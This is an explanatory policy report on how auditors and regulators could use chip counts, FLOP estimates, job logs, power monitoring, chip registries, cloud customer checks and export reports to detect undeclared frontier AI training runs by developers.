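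They also want someone to measure the auditors' work, for instance by checking whether two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so others can judge the quality. Both ideas need spare auditors, who will be scarce in 2028. Lawmakers could start with AAL-1 audits and require deeper ones as capacity grows. Brundage and colleagues favour increasing demand gradually, because asking auditors for more than they can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

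## Why chips are counted, and how the count can expose undeclared training

The first Illinois audits will probably be poor at finding a training run that a developer has left out of its files. Chip records can help auditors find such a run because the records can come from the companies that make and sell the hardware. An auditor who knows how many chips a developer has can estimate how much computing those chips could have done and ask the developer to account for it.

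### Why chips are easier to oversee than software

Compute governance means overseeing AI by monitoring or controlling the computing power it needs. The best-known case for it is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object. The paper argues that governments can detect large collections of chips, count the chips and withhold them from particular buyers, and that only a few companies supply them.

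Large collections of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, still considers it impossible to hide a frontier-scale data centre from satellite images and monitoring of the power grid. The sites have also grown. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, while xAI's Memphis site became the first with 100,000 Nvidia H100s in July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. But satellite images can't show what the chips inside are doing.

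Governments already withhold chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to more than a dozen countries. A model would be much harder to withhold once someone had published its weights.

Chips are also easy to count, because each has a serial number and a known peak speed, while there is no standard unit for the quality of a training method.

The supply of chips is concentrated at the factory but much less so further down the chain. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and the rest are supplied through a few large distributors, which usually sell to many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). A government can therefore count new chips fairly easily near the start of the chain, but each resale makes it harder to know who has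 them.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use control over chips for three purposes: to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets to develop it, and to enforce rules. Counting chips mainly serves the first purpose, and an international chip registry is one of their examples. They disagreed about which policies were desirable, and several of them worked at OpenAI at the time. They also warn that badly designed rules could invade privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, so they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

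### From a number of chips to a number of operations

The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve) and the length of the run. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about the same as an H100, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

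To find how many chips a training run needs, divide the size of the run by what one chip can do in the time available:

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

A developer would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips to reach the threshold in US state laws in 90 days, but only about 13,000 if the chips were 2.5 times as fast. So a record of the number of chips is of limited use unless it also gives the chip model.

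The number of chips needed also depends on utilisation and training time. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language model training between 20 and 60 per cent, so the 90-day run could need about 64,000 chips at the lowest rate or 21,000 at the highest. A developer training for a year at 40 per cent would need only about 8,000, but Erben and colleagues say leading developers' training runs usually last two to four months.

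An auditor can check the hardware estimate against a second one based on the model itself. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct its parameters. This gives a second formula:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would take about 67 days at 40 per cent utilisation to perform the simpler estimate's computation. If Meta had claimed to finish in ten days, an auditor would have known something was wrong.

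The two methods don't always agree so well. Erben and colleagues say the results can differ by a factor of two without any dishonesty, and they would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a company had broken the rules. A developer whose results differ by a factor between two and ten could be hiding a lot of computing.

### Compute accounting

The formulas can check a run that a developer has declared. Finding an undeclared run requires compute accounting, which compares all the computing a developer could have done with the computing it has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if the declared uses account for nearly all of the computing, there isn't enough left for a large secret project on those chips.

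An honest developer could use the same method to show that it has nothing to declare. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a company could show that it had trained nothing above a threshold, by verifying all its computing work and showing that the total matched the capacity of its data centres. Even an incomplete account is useful because it can put an upper limit on the possible size of an unaudited model, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

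Suppose a developer has 100,000 of the chips described above. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The developer declares a total of 2.6 × 10^26, including its experiments, failed runs and the computing it used to serve customers. That leaves 0.5 × 10^26 unexplained, which is half the US threshold but five times the EU's.

The auditor doesn't know that utilisation was 40 per cent, though, and a small change in this assumption makes a large difference:

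| Assumed utilisation | Computing the chips could have done | Unexplained after subtracting 2.6 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 per cent | 2.6 × 10^26 | About zero |
| 40 per cent | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 |
| 46 per cent | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 60 per cent | 4.7 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

If the chips ran at 50 per cent utilisation, the developer could have trained a secret model above the US threshold, but if they ran at 33 per cent, it has declared everything. Both figures are normal for training, so the chip count alone can't show whether the developer is hiding a model, only that the auditor needs to look further.

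An auditor who assumes high utilisation to avoid being fooled will also accuse honest companies. If a company with the same chips achieved 35 per cent utilisation and declared all of its work, an auditor who assumed 50 per cent would think that about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP was undeclared. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what companies achieve in practice, and giving less efficient companies technical help to reach it.

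### Records that would narrow the gap

The simplest first step is to check when the chips were installed. If 20,000 of the 100,000 chips spent the first 60 days in boxes, the developer's capacity was about 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP lower than the auditor thought. At 40 per cent utilisation, this would explain most of the gap.

Job logs are stronger evidence because the software that runs a cluster records which chips worked on each job and for how long. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the logs show that the declared work took 181 million of these, as it would at 40 per cent utilisation, 35 million remain. The auditor then has to guess the utilisation for only that remaining sixth of the chips' time. Even at 60 per cent, the developer could have used it for about 0.76 × 10^26 FLOP, too little for a model above the US threshold.

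A dishonest developer could alter the logs to show that its declared work took all 216 million chip-hours. That would imply a utilisation of 33 per cent, which wouldn't look suspicious. To catch this, the auditor needs evidence of how fast the declared runs really went. It could compare saved copies of the model with their dates, or rerun a short section of the training on the same kind of chip and time it.

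The auditor also needs to know which number format the developer used. Chips can run faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and Erben and colleagues say that 8-bit numbers typically double the peak speed of 16-bit ones. The figure of 10^15 assumes 16-bit numbers. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers at the same 40 per cent utilisation, its chips could have done 6.2 × 10^26 operations, and the unexplained part would grow from 0.5 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^26. When the format is uncertain, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest one, though this may overestimate the total.

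Repeated calculations can also create a false gap. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the same ratio applied to all the declared work in the example, the chips would have performed 3.9 × 10^26 operations. An auditor who measured that total could mistake the repeated work for the training of a secret model.

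### Measurements from outside the computer

A developer controls its own logs, so an auditor would like evidence that doesn't depend on them. Electricity use is one candidate, but it is hard to convert into FLOP because the power a chip draws depends on its temperature, its clock speed, the kind of calculation and how often it fetches data from memory. Baker and colleagues therefore also suggest checking whether the pattern of power use over time matches the work the developer has declared.

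*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect undeclared training from a data centre's power use. In most large training runs, the chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so the power use of the whole data centre rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that an operator had declared as inference (running a finished model to answer users), and it raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases. It needs only a meter that takes at least two readings per second.

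They then tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only one worked, and in its strongest form it hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, the operator also needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much computing to get an equally good model while using the disguise.

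This inefficiency would make the gap in the example less worrying. If the developer had to disguise a training run that used the unaccounted-for 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the resulting model would be no better than one trained openly with about 0.35 to 0.67 × 10^26 FLOP. These results come from simulated data centres and small models, so nobody knows yet whether they hold for a real frontier run.

A forum post, *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, reports a small experiment that tried to measure the amount of training directly, by estimating FLOP from the chips' power use, memory activity and network traffic. The typical error was about 10 per cent. When the author deliberately tried to mislead the estimator, the typical error rose to about 25 per cent, and the worst estimate was 41 per cent too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP would appear to be at the US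 threshold.

### Shavit's proposal

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a more ambitious three-part system that would let inspectors check what individual chips had been doing.

First, each chip would keep evidence of its work. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and store a digital fingerprint of the copy. The developer couldn't predict these moments, so it couldn't swap in harmless weights beforehand.

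Second, the developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. When an inspector found a fingerprint of a model's weights on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run that created those weights. The inspector would check the transcript by repeating a few short sections of the training on a small cluster that both sides trusted, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over its data.

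Governments would keep a registry that tracked chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would choose chips from it at random and examine them for fingerprints and signs of tampering. Without the registry, a developer could leave some of its chips unreported.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips, because a large training run leaves evidence on a large share of them. Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips used 32,000 of them for a secret run. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took no part is 0.68, so the chance of missing the run in six inspections is:

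0.68^6 ≈ 0.10

Six random inspections would therefore have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. A slower run would use fewer chips and be harder to find. If a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP were spread over a year on part of a 100,000-chip fleet, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 60 samples a year to have the same chance of catching it.

Searching the whole world for smaller runs would take far more work. Shavit estimates that finding runs of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

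The weakest part of the proposal is the transcript. Researchers have found ways to fake the kind of proof it relies on, and Shavit leaves a secure method to future work. Scientists also use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, and there was no simple way to tell this apart from training, so some chips would need an exemption. Two years later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for such a system was still not available. Governments could build the registry first, because it doesn't depend on the transcripts or the fingerprints.

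### Cheaper training

Better algorithms make a small gap more dangerous, though they don't make the count of operations less accurate. If improvements halved the computing needed every year, the unexplained 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the example would be enough a year later to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

The US threshold may already be too high to cover some leading models. Rahman cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025. If this is right, a developer could have trained GPT-5 with the 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP that might remain unexplained even after the auditor had read the job logs. The chip count could therefore have missed one of the best models of 2025, although it would have ruled out any model above the legal threshold.

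Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing them regularly. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. But they need to know the model exists, so this wouldn't help with a secret one.

More efficient training methods also undermine one way of checking developers' figures without access to their hardware. Larger training runs tend to produce better test scores, so a regulator could in principle estimate the computing used to train a model from its scores. If the developer had found a more efficient method, the regulator would overestimate the computing and might suspect a run that never happened.

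Another forum post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that checking only total training FLOP would not be enough to prevent secret AI development. The total doesn't reveal what a model learned to do. For example, a developer could declare a model's training compute accurately but conceal that it had trained the model to carry out cyberattacks.

### Computing used after the main training run

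Developers increasingly improve their models after the main training run and let them use more computing on each answer. Erben and colleagues say this has weakened the link between a model's initial training and its abilities. US state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, so an auditor has to include them in the declared total. But the laws don't count the computing a model uses to answer questions, even if it makes the answers much better.

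A developer could also claim that a secret training run was ordinary customer use. The auditor can test this claim by estimating how much text the computing would have processed. A model performs about two operations per active parameter to read or write a token, so a model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. If the unexplained 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP had all gone to serving customers, they would have used about 125 trillion tokens in 90 days. The auditor should be able to check that total against the developer's customer bills.

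This check is less precise than it looks, because chips often work much less efficiently when answering users than when training. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task and the hardware. At 10 per cent utilisation rather than 40, the same chips would have handled only about 31 trillion tokens in the same time. An auditor who found bills for 31 trillion tokens would need to measure the actual utilisation before deciding whether any computing was unaccounted for.

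Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the chips do the same kind of work while the model is producing answers to be scored. Checking power-meter readings for the pattern of ordinary training might therefore miss some reinforcement learning.

### Several sites and rented chips

A developer could try to avoid attention by splitting a training run across many small sites. Rahman's simulation suggests that this would cost about three times as much as using one site for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and would become much less efficient at larger scales. The simulation supports chip tracking as one of the countermeasures.

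Whether spreading chips across sites affects the count depends on what the law counts. The 2024 BIS proposal covered large clusters, so a developer could have stayed outside it by keeping every site small. A registry that adds up each owner's chips would include them wherever they were. The 100,000 chips in the example could do as much computing at fifty sites as at one, though probably less of that computing would be useful for training.

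Renting is a bigger problem, because a registry of owners lists the cloud company and not the customer who uses the chips. Three cloud companies could each rent 11,000 chips to the same developer for 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, each would supply about 0.34 × 10^26 FLOP, well below the US threshold of 10^26, but the developer's total would be just over it.

Cloud companies already have the records needed to fix this, because they bill customers for the time they use. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each provider calculate every large customer's total FLOP from its job logs and bills, and report it twice a year. Providers would also need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could otherwise divide its work among them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They designed it for export controls, and US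 export rules didn't directly regulate access through the cloud as of July 2026.

Cloud records are less independent when the cloud provider is also the developer. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so an auditor would have to verify its cloud records like any other company files.

### Chips outside US supply chains

Chip records are incomplete, partly because they leave out some older chips. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to find many of them. These older chips matter less each year as newer chips become faster. The records also don't list smuggled chips under the people who actually use them.

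A US record of sales wouldn't include the AI chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, because no American seller is involved. It could also miss some chips inside the United States, because Google designs its own and installs many of them in its own data centres without selling them.

An auditor could account for every operation on the listed chips and still miss a model trained entirely on unlisted ones. In 90 days, every 10,000 unlisted chips as fast as an H100 could add about 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 32,000 could complete a training run at the US threshold. If the chips were half as fast, it would take 64,000.

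This weakness is fairly small for an American developer that buys its hardware from Nvidia, but much larger for a Chinese developer. The Illinois law applies to developers wherever they are based, so a large Chinese company with users in Illinois could have to undergo an audit after training its model on chips that appear in no American record.

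## What a chip purchase report would contain and who would file it

Compute accounting starts with a list of the chips a developer controls. As of early December 2026, no US law in force required a general report of chips bought and used inside the country, so an auditor would have to start from the developer's own list. The federal government has required monthly reports on some chips that go abroad since 19 November 2026. Malaysia is planning a law that would require data centres to declare the chips they import.

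### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Reports on clusters had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. Until officials wrote a better definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined peak speed of 10^20 operations per second.

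BIS sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed quarterly reports. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, would have kept the same threshold for peak speed but raised the threshold for network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so sites joined by fast enough links might have counted as one cluster. The network condition excluded chips that couldn't easily work together, including any still in their boxes. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

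A company would have had to email BIS if it had acquired such a cluster or trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do either in the next six months. The emails would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

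The six-month forecast was more useful than the quarterly timetable. A developer could start a 90-day training run on 1 January and finish it two weeks before the April deadline. With the forecast, BIS should have heard about the run in October, if the company had already planned it and reported it honestly.

The reporting duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. It covered an American company's foreign branches but apparently not its subsidiaries incorporated abroad, even one that owned a data centre full of chips.

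For an auditor, the proposal's biggest weakness was that it didn't require BIS to ask how many chips a company had, which chip models it had or who had supplied them. BIS had to ask only about training, security, ownership of the AI model's weights and safety tests, though it could have added questions about chips.

The proposal appears to have gone no further after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. A later president could therefore require similar reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps those powers in force.

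### How many chips the cluster threshold means

BIS set its threshold as a speed, and a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The proposal covered "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a format. With 16-bit numbers, the threshold equals 100,000 Nvidia H100s. With 8-bit numbers, each chip is about twice as fast, so half as many would reach it:

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 chips

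A company with 60,000 H100s would therefore have been well below the threshold if speed was measured in the slower 16-bit format, and above it if measured in the faster format. The proposal referred to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" speed, which suggests the faster format. But it also said "for AI training", so a company that trained only with 16-bit numbers could have argued for the slower one.

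BIS did settle two other questions that could each have changed the result by a factor of two. It excluded sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and can double a chip's advertised speed. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does.

| Way of measuring speed | Chips as fast as an H100 | Chips 2.5 times as fast |
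|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit numbers with sparsity (excluded by BIS) | 25,000 | 10,000 |

Export rules avoid most of this problem by using total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, BIS multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. An H100's TPP is 16,000 with either 16-bit numbers (1,000 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (2,000 × 8). A cluster threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would have meant about 100,000 H100s.

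A threshold of 100,000 chips is also too high for finding undeclared training. A company with 40,000 H100s would have been below it in both formats. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could train a model with 10^26 operations in about 72 days. The company would have had to report the training run, but an auditor needs chip records mainly to catch companies that don't report their runs. The threshold would need to be about 8,000 chips to cover any H100 cluster able to reach 10^26 operations within a year.

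### What the report would say

The closest thing to a purchase report now in force in the United States is a monthly report on chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Filing it exempts chips for US-headquartered companies from the November 2026 licence requirement for those countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports contain. BIS will learn how many chips an American company sends to its data centres in the five countries, but not how many it installs in the United States.

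Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that a planned Malaysian law would require data centre operators to declare how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they import, how much electricity they use, where their facilities are, who operates them, and who their largest cloud customers are. The GPU declaration would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The bill is expected in Malaysia's parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

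| Information | Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | US monthly export reports, November 2026 | Malaysia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Whoever acquires or holds the cluster | Parties to the transaction, their ultimate parent companies and other end users | Operators and largest cloud customers |
| Chip type | Not specified | Product name, stock code and export category | Unclear |
| Amount | Total computing power | Number of chips and TPP | Number imported |
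| Place | Location of the cluster | Ultimate destination | Location of the facility |
| Serial numbers | Not specified | Not listed | Unclear |
| Timing | Quarterly under the 2024 proposal | First business day of the next month | Ongoing |

An auditor could use the American export report with few changes. It lists the type and quantity of chips, which are enough to calculate how much computing they could do, and the names of parent companies, which would help to connect purchases by different subsidiaries. Adding serial numbers would let officials recognise the same chip in a later report, and adding the date when each batch started working would keep auditors from counting chips that were still in storage.

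Officials also have to decide who may read the reports. BIS would have kept answers to its 2024 questions confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Confidentiality would protect companies from rivals and thieves, but it could keep the records from an auditor hired under the Illinois law. The developer could give the auditor a copy of its filing, but a dishonest one could alter the copy or leave out a subsidiary. A reporting law could solve this by letting officials confirm a developer's total to its auditor without disclosing anyone else's records.

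Malaysia may be more open, since its government wants to record Nvidia's data centre customers in a "public registry", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, has instead called for secure, confidential reporting because most data centre operators have promised their clients secrecy.

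### Who would file it

Chip designers are the easiest companies to regulate because there are few of them and each knows its direct customers. But their sales records don't always show where resold chips end up. The final buyers have that information, though there are many more of them to supervise, and some have a reason not to report their purchases.

A data centre operator knows what is in its building, but it may not own the machines. In a colocation centre, the operator supplies space, electricity and cooling, and its tenants bring their own hardware. Tan told The Straits Times that these operators may not know who ultimately uses the computing power. For example, *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix, a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, as a tenant that brought in its own servers and AI chips.

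Some companies that rent data centre space don't keep their chips there. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has acknowledged that companies rented space in the country's data centres, imported GPUs legally and then smuggled them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. If only the data centre operator had to report, it would rely on its tenants to say which chips had arrived and which had left. It would be safer to make the importer or owner file the report and have the operator confirm that the chips are there.

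Malaysia already controls the export of American AI chips, and in July 2026 it added requirements for their transit and transshipment, but officials couldn't learn from these rules who was importing the chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December, to explain why he had asked the United States for a list of buyers. The sellers had this information, but no rule required them to share it with Malaysia's government.

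### One batch of chips

An example makes the differences between these designs clearer. Suppose a chip designer has 20,000 chips made, each as fast as an H100, and sells them all to a server maker. The server maker puts them into servers and sells those to a cloud company in Texas, which rents them to an AI developer for 90 days. Three years later, the cloud company sells 6,000 of the chips to a reseller. The reseller sells 1,500 to each of four American companies, one of which moves its chips to its own data centre in Malaysia.

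The table shows which events each design would record. The second column assumes that anyone buying at least 5,000 chips at once must file a report.

| Event | Designer reports its sales | Buyers of 5,000 or more report | 2024 cluster proposal | November 2026 export reports | Chip registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the server maker | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sale to the cloud company | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
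| Rental to the developer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sale to the reseller | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sales to four small buyers | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Move to Malaysia | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it records location |

The 2024 proposal would not have required a report on any of these 20,000 chips. With 16-bit numbers, their combined peak is 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the threshold. The developer's 90-day run would not have been reportable either, because it would use at most about 0.6 × 10^26 operations. BIS would have learned of the chips only if the cloud company had connected them to a much larger cluster.

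Reports from large buyers cover more of the chain, but they are easy to misread. The server maker reports 20,000 chips, the cloud company reports the same 20,000 and the reseller reports 6,000. An official who added these up would count 46,000 chips when only 20,000 exist. The reports would still list the cloud company as the owner of the 6,000 chips it had sold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so an auditor could suspect the cloud company of hiding a training run nearly twice the size of the EU threshold. Serial numbers and reports of sales would prevent both mistakes.

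If the law covered only loose chips, the second sale would go unreported, because the cloud company buys servers. US export rules avoid this gap by controlling certain advanced chips even after a manufacturer has built them into a board or server.

The four small buyers show how a company could stay below a minimum reporting quantity by splitting its purchases. If one person controlled all four, their 6,000 chips could perform about 0.76 × 10^26 operations in a year without any of the buyers filing a report. A rule could prevent this by counting all the chips that related companies own, rather than the size of each order. The FRONTIER Act already adds together the AI spending of affiliated companies.

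### A continuing registry

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* examines a chip registry as an alternative. In comments on BIS's 2024 proposal, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, suggested a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States.

A registry would keep one entry per serial number, so nobody would count a chip twice when its owner changed. The owner would also have to update the entry after moving or scrapping the chip. In the example, the registry would show the cloud company with 14,000 chips and each small buyer with 1,500.

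A registry differs from a purchase report mainly by requiring every later owner to take part, including small companies that will never train a frontier model. Limiting it to large collections would exempt most of these companies, but the four small buyers would again go unrecorded. A compromise would be to register every sale and require only large owners to report where their chips are and how they are used, though even a complete registry would not record the rental.

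### Why rented computing escapes

A company that rents computing power instead of buying chips has no purchase to report. Export controls had the same gap. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of American AI chips.

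The November 2026 rule closes part of the gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA estimates that this equals about 750 H100s. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 0.95 × 10^25 operations, just under the EU threshold. The 2024 cluster threshold was more than a hundred times as high as the new rule's limit.

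An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between sites that work as a single pool, because the rule counts the chips in "linked data centres" together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says a licence may also be needed if a customer from another country is training a model for a Chinese company. A Chinese company might still be able to rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers, since each rental would be below the limit.

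A foreign data centre that starts providing this much computing to a restricted company must get a licence, even if it bought its chips years earlier. Centres that were already doing so have until about mid-February 2027 to get one.

BIS relies on hardware sellers to enforce the rule. They must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether companies or people from the listed countries own or control any of those customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre's refusal or inability to answer is a warning sign for the seller. These checks create records of who rents computing power, but the records mostly stay with the companies. The checks are also meant to identify Chinese customers, so they wouldn't show how much computing power an American developer had rented.

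The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be claiming a wider power than before, because it is regulating a service provided by foreign companies as well as the export of chips. BIS had earlier supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant this power. The act would give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis, which would help BIS defend the rule if a data centre challenged it in court. The act wouldn't create a general duty to report chip purchases. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

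### Identity checks on cloud customers

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a more general solution in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government, much as banks must do with their customers. The government would adjust the computing threshold as technology changed.

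These checks would record the one event in the example that a registry misses. They would also give the government more control than a purchase report, since a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but a seller can't easily take back a chip. But the checks would miss a developer that owned its hardware or divided its work among providers that didn't share records.

An auditor would therefore need both kinds of record. Suppose the developer in the example owned 25,000 chips and also rented the cloud company's 20,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its own chips could perform about 0.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so an auditor who saw only the registry would think it couldn't have reached the US threshold in that time. The rented chips would bring the total to about 1.4 × 10^26. The auditor would also have to subtract them from the cloud company's capacity to avoid counting the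 same computing twice.

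## How missing or false chip reports could be found

An auditor who adds up a developer's owned and rented chips relies on what companies have declared. A company's purchase report may include chips that never arrived or that the company has since sold, and it may omit others the company bought. To find these errors, officials need evidence from someone other than the company that filed the report, or from the chips themselves.

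### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public BIS's records of applications to sell AI chips to China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868. The Chinese technology company Tencent and a subsidiary were allowed to buy about 150,000, half from Nvidia and half from its rival AMD.

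EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS had marked the approved entries "Approved, not shipped". The BIS summary was six months old when the committee released it. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce Department official had told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China.

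Counting approved chips as delivered would have greatly overstated the computing power sent to China, because hardly any of the chips had arrived. If each approved chip were as fast as an H100, 879,868 of them running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, enough for 27 training runs at the US threshold.

An accurate report of a chip sale could still leave the chips recorded in the wrong country. Servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said on 30 November that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

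### How much smuggling there is

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough because smugglers hide their sales. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation, which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. At 2023 prices of $10,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be between 25,000 and 100,000 chips. The true number could be lower if the $1 billion includes whole servers or the smugglers' markup, or higher if the reporters missed some of the trade.

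Even 25,000 chips, the bottom of this range, could do about four-fifths of a training run at the US threshold in 90 days, if they were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. But a single developer would need most of these chips to train a frontier model, and the investigation doesn't show that anyone obtained that many.

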